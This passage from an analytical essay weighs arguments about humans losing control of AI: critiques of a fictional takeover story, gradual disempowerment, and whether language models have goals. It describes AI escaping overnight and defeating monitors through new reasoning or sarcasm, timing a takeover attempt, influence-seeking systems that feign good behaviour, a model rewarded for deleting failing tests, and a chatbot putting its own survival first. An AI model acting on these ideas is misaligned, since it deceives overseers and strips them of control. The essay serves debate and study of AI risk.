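The critic concedes that one change deserves special attention: the AI may have been cooperating only until it could win, a possibility Bostrom raised. A commenter on Barak's review works through a simple model in which an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day and the AI acts once it believes the chance has reached 23%. If developers make the AI overestimate its chance by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. They will probably stop it and can then study what went wrong. But if the AI waits until it believes the chance is 99%, the same trick makes it act only when its real chance is 94%.

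Capability in this model grows in a straight line, but people may still get no useful warning. Barak answers that the model assumes a single AI that cares only about takeover. If there were many copies and several companies released similar systems, somebody would probably catch one of them attempting a takeover. An AI with other covert aims would also have reasons to misbehave long before it could seize power. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on the AI systems not coordinating and on people recognising the behaviour they catch for what it is.

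Collier adds that no fixed level of intelligence makes an AI "capable of taking over", because that also depends on how people respond and what other AI systems they have. Some plans may also need slow physical experiments. The biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could carry out the kind of bioengineering in the book's takeover story without many rounds of laboratory work. There may be a wide range of capability in which AI outperforms human experts but still could not defeat humanity. That would give people more time, but they would still face the problem of the first system that could.

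### The Sable story

Much of the argument over whether the book assumes a jump is about its takeover story. A fictional company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours overnight, and during the run Sable forms a plan to escape. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a key later event, in which the AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that humanity will turn to superintelligence for cures.

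Harms says the book delays the intelligence explosion until after the AI controls the planet to show that the argument doesn't need one. He was answering an early version of Collier's review, which called an intelligence explosion essential to everything that followed. In the comments under his post, Collier conceded that she had chosen "the most extreme formulation" and that it was inaccurate. The published review now refers to fast takeoff instead. But she maintained that the story needs some radical discontinuity between Sable and earlier systems, because in one night Sable gains both the desire and the ability to escape.

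A commenter disputed this with passages from the book. In the story, models had reasoned about how to avoid retraining as far back as 2024. Sable has the same desire but can now act on it, and even a perfectly gradual story must include a first time that a model can. The commenter also pointed out that Galvanic's engineers had designed Sable to reason mostly in lists of numbers instead of English, whereas Collier had written that Sable itself invents a private form of reasoning that people cannot read. The commenter thought the technical advances behind Sable were no larger than those between some real generations of models.

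Another commenter accepted the correction but thought Collier's point still held, because later in the run Sable develops a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats Galvanic's monitoring. The same commenter suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could answer this by having an update scramble the model's reasoning, which would defeat the monitoring without making the model more capable. One example in the exchange is a monitor with no sense of humour, which works until the model starts to use sarcasm. The model's sentences still look acceptable, but they no longer mean what the monitor takes them to mean.

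The most useful result of the exchange seems to be the distinction between a jump in capability and a sudden failure of oversight. The argument depends on oversight failing at a bad moment. A capability jump can cause this, but a small change in how a model reasons could be enough.

Barak remains unconvinced by the story because he reads the overnight run as a small addition to a much larger training process. He does not believe that an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after 16 more hours. Collier's remaining objection is broader. The book describes human safeguards as shallow tricks and the AI's abilities as deep, so the abilities must eventually defeat the safeguards. She calls this "a decision about how to use adjectives". Put less dismissively, Yudkowsky and Soares are proposing that safeguards can hold up to some threshold of ability, beyond which none can.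 Steady progress could cross such a threshold, but they would need to show that it exists.

### Which claims lean on discontinuity

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit looked for assumptions of this kind in 2022, three years before the book came out. In a post on what he called continuity assumptions, he identified points in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published the same year, that rely on discontinuity. This is helpful because rejecting a jump weakens some of the list's claims much more than others.

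Yudkowsky's warning that fast gains in capability may break many safeguards at once depends on speed. If the gains came slowly, the safeguards would be more likely to break one at a time, and people could repair each before the next one broke. His claim that many problems of superintelligence will not appear in weaker, safer systems also becomes less plausible if each generation closely resembles the last, although a system that hides its aims could still conceal a problem. But his claim that training can produce a system with goals other than the ones it rewards does not depend on speed, as the coin-collecting program showed.

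Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, is similarly pessimistic for different reasons. His 2025 essay series "Foom & Doom" predicts a sharp leap. He expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain, and he doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent. He thinks this other kind of AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further research. It would learn mainly from rewards, whereas language models learn much of their behaviour by imitating people, so he sees less reason to expect it to pick up human decency.

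If he is right, steady progress in language models and their good behaviour are not very reassuring, because the danger would come from a different kind of system. Commenters on the series dispute the leap, and they have some precedent, since new methods in AI have tended to need years of engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that researchers invented the architecture behind modern chatbots in 2017 and that it matured in 2022. But this pattern does not rule out an exception.

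Barak objects more broadly to appeals to an unknown breakthrough. If someone assumes that a future discovery will build on today's capabilities and also make today's safety methods useless, no evidence from existing systems can count against them. This objection applies only partly to Byrnes, because he describes the kind of AI he has in mind and researchers can debate whether it would work as he says. But his argument is separate from the claim that today's language models will become dangerous through gradual additions, and doesn't support it.

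### Certain, likely and possible failure

Much of the dispute is about how strong a conclusion each side has in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that failure is close to certain. This requires that nothing people learn beforehand can be enough, however long they have and whatever help they get from weaker AI. A sharp enough break in the trend, or a threshold beyond which every safeguard fails, might make that believable. Even then, failure would not be certain, because a method that people developed on weaker systems might happen to work on the stronger one. Collier is right that the argument that people get only one try cannot by itself show that failure is nearly certain.

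The claim that failure is likely requires less. Its defenders have to show that safeguards usually fail when AI first becomes able to take over, for instance because misaligned systems hide their aims or because companies leave too little time for repairs. A jump would strengthen this case considerably, but fast continuous growth might strengthen it almost as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, holds roughly this position. In the discussion of Barak's review, he agrees that progress will be fairly continuous. But he expects it to be so fast that people will not repeatedly catch AI systems scheming against their developers and seizing a data centre before one succeeds.

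The argument needs no jump to show that failure is possible and likely enough to worry about. It needs only that AI keeps improving, that some systems acquire unintended goals, and that people might not correct them in time. Several of the critics accept this. Collier says she would agree with a book that claimed an "unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying. Barak thinks that failures could keep growing until one is catastrophic if people do not deal with the earlier ones.

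## The view that control can be lost in small steps

Some researchers think people could lose control of AI without any leap in capability. In their accounts, companies, governments and individuals hand work to AI systems one task at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody can take it back. The accounts differ on whether any AI system has to seek power for this to happen.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

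Christiano (2019) gave the best-known early version of this view in *What failure looks like*. He thought the usual picture of a powerful AI taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong, and he described two other problems that could develop together.

One danger arises because trial and error works only when people can measure the results. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows which attempts succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects people to get better at achieving measurable goals faster than they get better at achieving what they care about. A police force with AI help might reduce complaints by suppressing them and make the public feel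 safe by hiding its failures.

At first people would notice problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to stop working as the systems become more complex, because people would then need AI to find the corrections, and that AI would also be working towards something measurable. Meanwhile people would be getting richer, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that it was. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

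The other problem is that training may produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would do good work in order to be trusted with more responsibility, and training rewards good work. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect many such systems. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do its job properly before it was sophisticated enough to gain from seeking influence.

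Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved rewards them for appearing that way. They might be useful for years. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, people might be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. In such a crisis, the influence-seeking systems would gain more by keeping their influence than by cooperating, and each failure would make the crisis worse.

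Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. Suppose a city depends on five automated systems that each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all five fail together on one day in ten billion. If the systems are copies of one model and react to a crisis in the same way, they could all fail together on as many as one day in a hundred.

This story does include a sudden change, which comes when people's dependence on the systems, after growing smoothly, reaches the point where they can no longer recover if the systems fail. Christiano still expects both problems to be worse if progress is fast, and a fast enough takeoff would look more like the traditional story, with the same problems unfolding inside one AI lab.

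### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a loss of control in which no AI system needs to seek power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they cannot run without people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote and shop, but the systems' dependence on human work may matter even more. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state run without human work.

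In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People spend the money they earn from work, which gives companies a reason to provide what people want. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would reach people, and companies would have less reason to serve them.

Companies would still have good reasons to replace human workers with AI. They can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. And if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which makes the switch harder to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to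 zero. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

People might stay rich while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without healthy human communities. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies would adopt the personality after a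 few lines of prompting.

States need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect, while automated security forces would leave no one to refuse orders. The comparison with oil supports only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway also still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work.

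Influence between these systems can work against people as well as protect them. Governments might restrain companies, for example, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would rely on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them.

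The argument is most convincing if AI replaces people almost everywhere. As long as a few essential jobs still need people, those people can bargain, much as a few train drivers can bring a city to a halt by striking.

### How one company might lose the ability to go back

A hypothetical insurance company shows how delegation can become hard to reverse. It receives 1,000 claims a day and employs 100 people, who each decide ten.

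The company first has an AI system draft the decisions on claims. An employee can check 40 drafts a day, so the company needs only 25 people. They still read every claim and can notice the system's mistakes. Next, the company lets the system approve claims by itself, and people check one in 20, or 50 a day, which two people can handle. Finally, a second AI system takes over the checking, and the two employees read its monthly report.

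Returning decisions to people becomes hard once the system approves claims, because the company then loses most of the employees who know how to decide them. Suppose an experienced employee can train four others in two years. If the company had kept 25 employees, it could have more than 100 again after two years. If it had kept only two, it would have 50 after four years and need six to pass 100. It could save time by hiring from competitors, unless they had automated too.

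If an AI system also does the monitoring, the employees might never learn that something needed correcting. If both AI systems overlooked the same kind of mistake, the monthly report would look fine.

Each step saves money, and a manager who refused one might have to charge more than competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such pressure to push out those who resist. The company could still switch off its AI systems, but it couldn't then pay most of its customers' claims.

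Christiano described the same process on a much larger scale in an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could also stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. The insurance company faces only the first of these obstacles, since the second requires AI systems that would resist.

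### Damage that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to restore order together. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

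A decisive catastrophe has one source, and its effects quickly reach everything. Accumulative harms come from many AI systems, each affecting only part of society, and become dangerous as they interact. This gradual change ends in a sudden one, as it does in Christiano's account.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which quickly spread from one region and disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that people couldn't recover from one, since economies and supply chains largely did.

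### The same argument or a different one?

The accounts keep different parts of the four-premise argument:

| Account | Capability | Agency | Misalignment | Failed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | AI outcompetes human reasoning | Limited to pursuing set measures | In the measures people choose | Yes |
| Christiano, influence-seeking systems | Many systems together could overpower people | Yes | In the AI systems | Yes |
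| Kulveit and colleagues | AI does most work better or more cheaply | Not needed | In economies, cultures and states | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh | AI can cause serious local harm | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |

Only Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems keeps all four premises of the classic argument, applying them to many systems. It shows that the argument can work without a break in the capability trend, but it doesn't establish whether training produces influence-seeking systems.

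Gradual disempowerment is a different argument with a similar conclusion. If researchers found a way to make every AI system do exactly what its owner intended, influence-seeking systems would no longer be a problem, but the insurance company would still have the same reasons to automate. A defender of the classic argument therefore can't use gradual disempowerment to show that AI systems will turn against people.

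The remedies differ too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the result of many systems. Much of its remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and ensure that people's needs are met. Kasirzadeh's scenario departs even further from the classic argument, because people could misuse AI throughout and remain in control of each system until society collapsed.

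The arguments support each other in one way, because delegation gives AI systems broad access that lets a less capable misaligned agent do serious harm.

### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known opposing case. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI creates benefits and risks when people deploy it, rather than when researchers develop it.

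Deployment takes time because companies have to turn a capability into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will have many opportunities to shape AI's effects, even if its capabilities improve quickly or AI begins to improve itself.

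They also think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A bank, for example, might require two employees to sign every large transfer. But this protects the bank only if the employees examine what they sign. People stopped the Hugging Face break-in only once it was under way, which also counts against the more confident version of their claim about control.

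Slow adoption is a better answer to fears of a sudden takeover than to fears of gradual disempowerment, which is a process of adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Another reply, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, interprets Narayanan as expecting that within a few decades AI will be able to replace people in much of what they do. If that is right, he forecasts the main condition for gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop there, but they consider it futile to plan for what comes afterwards, because they think we can no more predict it than people at the start of the industrial revolution could have predicted computers.

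The main disagreement is about whether people would use their opportunities to intervene. A law could require a person to approve every insurance decision, and since it would apply to all insurers, none would lose customers to a less careful competitor. Applying a common rule across countries is harder, especially for armies and export industries. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule when it costs them more money.

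Narayanan and Kapoor's other answer is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, which society gradually loses in Kasirzadeh's scenario. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe how people responded when malicious programs began to spread across the internet. People paid researchers to report flaws, automated their testing and repaired software more effectively, rather than restricting access to computers. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, that many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and that the US government has done little to prepare. They make a good case that resilience could work, but their account of government gives little reason to expect that there will be enough of it.

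Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, so in their accounts society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that competition and automated policing would defeat it. But they don't show that these pressures would be stronger than organised opposition from people who were losing their jobs and political influence.

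Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause sudden social change before such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. Gradual progress in AI could therefore lead to an abrupt political reaction, which might slow the technology or change who controls it.

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, takes a position between the two sides. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she wrote that a takeover without "a step change in anything" was possible but seemed less likely. She left her reasons for another time, so the remark is weak evidence. It also concerns a small group of people or AI systems taking over the world, whereas gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seize power.

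### Measuring disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to detect a loss of human influence. Economists could track AI's share of national income separately from the shares that go to workers and to owners of capital. Researchers could also measure the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular writing and entertainment people still create. In government, they could examine AI's role in law and policing and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

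These are proposals, and their results would be hard to interpret. A doctor who uses AI to make better diagnoses and one who approves its diagnoses without reading them would both count as using AI, though the first may gain influence and the second has lost some. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system. It would show when agents became capable of transforming a field, but it wouldn't measure how much authority people had given them.

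A more direct test would measure how long people would need to take a task back from AI, and whether they would notice that they should. The insurance company could find out by switching off its AI systems for one day each year and having its employees decide the claims. With 25 employees it would get through 250 of 1,000 claims, and with two it would get through 20.

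## The view that language models have no goals

The classic argument and Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems are both about AI systems that pursue their own goals. Some critics doubt that language models have any. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty AI that wanted to destroy humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. If language models can't have goals, the agency premise is false for them, however capable they become.

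Critics who say language models have no goals make at least three separate claims. One is that a model trained to predict text has no stake in what happens. Another is that any apparent goal belongs to a role the model is playing. Some also argue that models lack the memory, understanding of the world or desires needed to have a goal. Answering one of these claims may not answer the others.

### No stake in the outcome

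The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that people use the word "goal" for both the drives of evolved creatures and the targets of digital systems. Creatures can't give up their drives, which apply in every situation and come with a deep impulse to stay alive. A digital system's targets are narrow, depend on context and involve no self to preserve. He thinks nearly all stories of AI domination treat these targets as if they were evolved drives.

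Boudry's main example is deception. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but genes for good markings leave more copies of themselves, so their spread depends on whether the deception works. Once developers have released a language model, nothing about its future depends on whether it fools a user. Boudry therefore thinks that language models only appear to deceive, much as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to love. He expects a language model that gets no input to sit there forever.

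He is right that language models have not gone through a struggle for survival. But a system can steer towards an outcome without having anything to gain from it. A trained chess program gains nothing by winning, and it still wins. The loss-of-control argument also doesn't require an inborn wish to survive, since self-preservation can be an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps achieve other goals. And a system that waits for instructions may still be hard to stop after it receives them.

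### Why prediction does not reward steering

A more precise version of the claim is based on how pre-training works. For each token, training penalises the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the villain's plan fails 70% of the time in one kind of story, and the model gives failure a probability of *q*. Its average penalty is then −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is about 0.61 using natural logarithms, compared with about 0.69 at *q* = 0.5.

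Training pushes a language model to match how often things happen in the text, whatever a villain in that text wants. A better model will describe the failure of the villain's plan as convincingly as its success. Training makes the model better at predicting people who pursue goals, but never rewards it for achieving those goals.

During pre-training, the model's predictions also have no effect on what it sees next, because the next token comes from an existing document even if the model predicted something else. A system that wanted its predictions to be accurate might try to make the world more predictable or to prevent people from interrupting it, but pre-training can't reward either behavior.

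This is strong evidence about what pre-training rewards, but weaker about what the finished model contains. Training can produce a tendency that nobody meant to reward, as it did in the program that ran to the coin's old spot. But that program got its rewards by acting in a world. A pure predictor doesn't act during training, so any goals it has would have to come from somewhere else.

Gwern thinks language models get goals from their training text. The people who wrote it pursue goals, so a model that imitates them well will also imitate their planning. He points out that language models produce plans even when nobody asks for one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from an Anthropic model that had only been pre-trained. They gave it the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's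 continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows.

A model can evidently pick up goal-seeking behaviour by imitation. But Linda and David want incompatible things, and the same model can continue the story from either side. Human writing contains many conflicting goals, most of them pursued with mistakes. A model learns from it to act out almost any goal, which gives it no particular reason to favour one.

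### Simulators and role play

In 2022 a writer using the name Janus proposed calling such models simulators. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, explains that earlier writers on AI safety had mostly compared three designs: agents with built-in goals, genies that carry out an order and wait for the next, and oracles that answer questions. A simulator can imitate all three without being any of them, just as the laws of physics govern a thief and a police officer without having the goals of either.

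Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. A chatbot's software places a description of a helpful assistant before the user's first message, and the model continues the text as that character would. The character can change during a conversation, because everything the user writes becomes part of the text that the model continues. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues explain this as the model playing a role found in its training text, which is full of people who fear death and fictional machines that attack humans to protect themselves.

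The game of 20 questions illustrates the difference between a role and a mind. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model asked to do the same needn't settle on any object. It gives answers that are consistent with the earlier ones, and at the end it names something that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, which would be hard to explain if it had been thinking of one object all along. On this account, a character's goals are similarly unsettled, and each new line of text narrows down which character the model is playing.

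Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". But they warn against taking much comfort from this. If a chatbot with access to email persuades someone to send money to a real bank account, the money is gone even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler. An agent that plays a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who has one.

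That reply refutes the claim that role play is harmless in itself, but it doesn't show that the role will last. A model may leave a dangerous role as easily as it took it on. Shanahan and colleagues also limited their account to models before reinforcement learning. They were unsure how well the comparison with role play holds after that training, and thought the distinction between the simulator and its characters might begin to break down.

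### What changes when training rewards results

Suppose that in the training text, programmers facing a failing test ask for help 60% of the time, try to fix the code 30% of the time and delete the test 10% of the time. A model that predicts this text well gives the three responses those same probabilities. Reinforcement learning instead scores an output by what it achieves, whether or not it resembles existing text.

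Now suppose developers reward the model whenever no failing test remains. Asking for help never earns the reward, attempting a fix earns it half the time, and deleting the test always earns it. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies a response's probability by its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Response | Average reward | Before | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
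|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for help | 0 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Try to fix the code | 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 9% |
| Delete the test | 1 | 10% | 40% | 91% |

Real algorithms move in much smaller steps, and developers often limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. Still, the example shows how the reward differs from further training on the same text, which would have kept deletion at 10%. The reward makes deletion the usual response because of its result. The model could delete tests from the start, so it needed no new ability, and no single round turned it from a predictor into something else.

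A model that always deletes failing tests may have learned only a habit. If the tests became impossible to delete, it might just keep trying to delete them. A habit becomes more like a goal when the training tasks vary so much that no fixed response works, because training then rewards models that try something else after a failure. Soares's argument about long tasks applies to language models trained this way, but it describes a tendency, and training in 2025 had not made models fully goal-directed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities towards the goals they were given.

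Reinforcement learning can create goal-seeking without any human text to imitate. As Marks and colleagues note, neural networks that started with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Their skill at steering towards a win can't be a role borrowed from human players. It is uncertain how much new goal-seeking reinforcement learning creates in a language model, which already has a large stock of human behaviour to draw on when post-training begins.

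### A character that lasts

Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Their evidence includes a test in which testers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, including a remark about hiding its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Its training very probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model apparently picked a secret that an AI character would be likely to have.

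This supports the view that apparent goals can be roles. Other experiments show how easily training can alter the role. Marks and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by what the examples imply about the character. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is following instructions.

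Stories can have a similar effect. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on third-person stories about human characters, which gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant was like. The assistants still took on traits from the characters they resembled.

Companies also shape the character deliberately, using post-training to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness (*Open Character Training*, 2025). According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), this training puts traits and values into the model's weights, where they form a stable character beneath every conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the helpful assistant as a privileged character rather than one passing role among many, and adds that the malicious character in experiments like the one with insecure code also returns without an explicit prompt. A post-trained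 model can therefore return to the same role in every conversation, even though a base model may drop a role at the end of a scene.

A harder question is whether a model has goals apart from the character's. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. People who compare the model to a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, think that something alien plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could drop the act. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes at all. A third possibility is that a simple mechanism, called a router, chooses which character the model plays. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, for example, it might learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored. None of the characters would aim to keep the user engaged, but the system as a whole would behave as though it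 had that aim.

Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They consider one reason to think that the Assistant accounts for most of the behaviour, which is that a model may learn little that is new during post-training. This reason should get weaker as developers do more post-training, so if goals outside the character do develop, they could also develop gradually.

### Memory, world models and desires

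A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software keeps a record and feeds it back in. This limits long-term goals, but an engineer can remove much of the limit. Shanahan and colleagues point out, for example, that a model playing 20 questions could commit to an object by writing the object's name in notes that the other player can't see.

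The absolute claim that models have no understanding of the world is hard to defend. Predicting how varied chess games continue requires a grasp of the rules, and predicting David's lukewarm reference requires some model of ambition. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare language models with several philosophical theories of internal representation and argue that the models meet key conditions of each. They treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate matter, since a system could represent the world well without trying to change it.

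Philosophers disagree more about desires. Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?* that when people answer our questions, we normally assume they do so because they want to be cooperative and believe their words will help. Philosophers dispute whether the same explanation fits a model that produces similar words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no strong evidence that models have the agency people attribute to them. Even if a model's words correspond to things in the world, the model may not intend them to.

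Interpretationists, by contrast, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that on this view even very simple creatures can have desires, and that desires require neither consciousness nor intelligence. Soares's behaviourist sense of wanting is similar, but depends even less on what goes on inside the system.

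The weaker sense is enough for the loss-of-control argument. If an agent runs a command that deletes a database, the data disappears even if the command had no literal meaning for the agent. Inner desires would still matter indirectly if they made it easier to predict what a system would do in a new situation.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences that models express have any such influence. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities, and used those choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices not used to make them, so the preferences were quite consistent.

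The models then did writing and translation tasks that the instructions described as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. A model that desired the outcomes it ranked highly should have worked harder for them. But other language models, judging the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake, picked the one written for the higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time. Chance would give 50%.

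The models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort, the entries won 76.8% of comparisons. Entries from models described as "world-class" beat those from models described as "skilled" 61.2% of the time, which fits the idea that models play the role they are given.

This is good evidence against reading a model's stated preferences as motives, but weaker evidence about goals in general. The models had no reason to think the sponsor was real, and a person doing a writing exercise might also ignore an imaginary prize. The models also weren't indifferent to every outcome. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached, perhaps because post-training had taught them to avoid helping with harm. The experiment didn't test whether an agent keeps pursuing a goal that someone has assigned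 to it.

### The model, the run and many runs

People who say that language models have no goals may mean that the model itself has none, that a particular run of it has none, or that no goal persists from one run to the next. A run is one continuous stretch of work, from the first instruction until the software stops. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a model with no goal of its own could pursue a burglar's goal in one run and a detective's in the next.

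Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, state the argument in terms of advanced systems that seek power in pursuit of their goals. The argument doesn't require those goals to belong to the model's weights rather than to a character the model plays. At a minimum, it requires a run in which an unintended goal lasts long enough for the system to escape human control. Neither the simulator view nor the absence of desires in a richer sense rules this out.

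A goal doesn't strictly have to persist across runs to be dangerous, but it is much more dangerous if it does. If each run lasts an hour and leaves nothing behind, people can correct a bad goal by letting the run end. A system also couldn't cooperate for months while waiting for a chance to seize control unless something carried its goal from one run to the next. Boudry, following Drexler, points out that many current systems consist of dozens of models called up for brief tasks, with no lasting entity to carry a goal. But a goal can last without such an entity. It might be part of the character that post-training has put into the weights, or the software might store it in a file and supply it to each new run.

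Suppose a company starts 10,000 runs in a day, and in 1% of them the model happens to adopt a harmful role. About 100 runs would be harmful, probably with different aims, and the other 9,900 might help catch them. If post-training has instead given the Assistant itself a harmful aim, all 10,000 runs could share it without communicating. Ending individual runs would no longer help, and the developers would have to retrain or withdraw the model.

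If the shoggoth view were correct and the model itself had a goal behind every character, the main effect would be to make the problem harder to detect. The Assistant's good behaviour would be weak evidence of what the model might do in an unfamiliar situation. The loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on that view, because an ordinary character with a bad aim and enough time could also do the damage.

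## Can tools and loops turn a language model into an agent?

A language model returns a piece of text and stops, so on its own it can't pursue a goal for hours. A scaffold makes this possible by calling the model repeatedly.

### The agent loop

Most agents built on language models follow the same short procedure:

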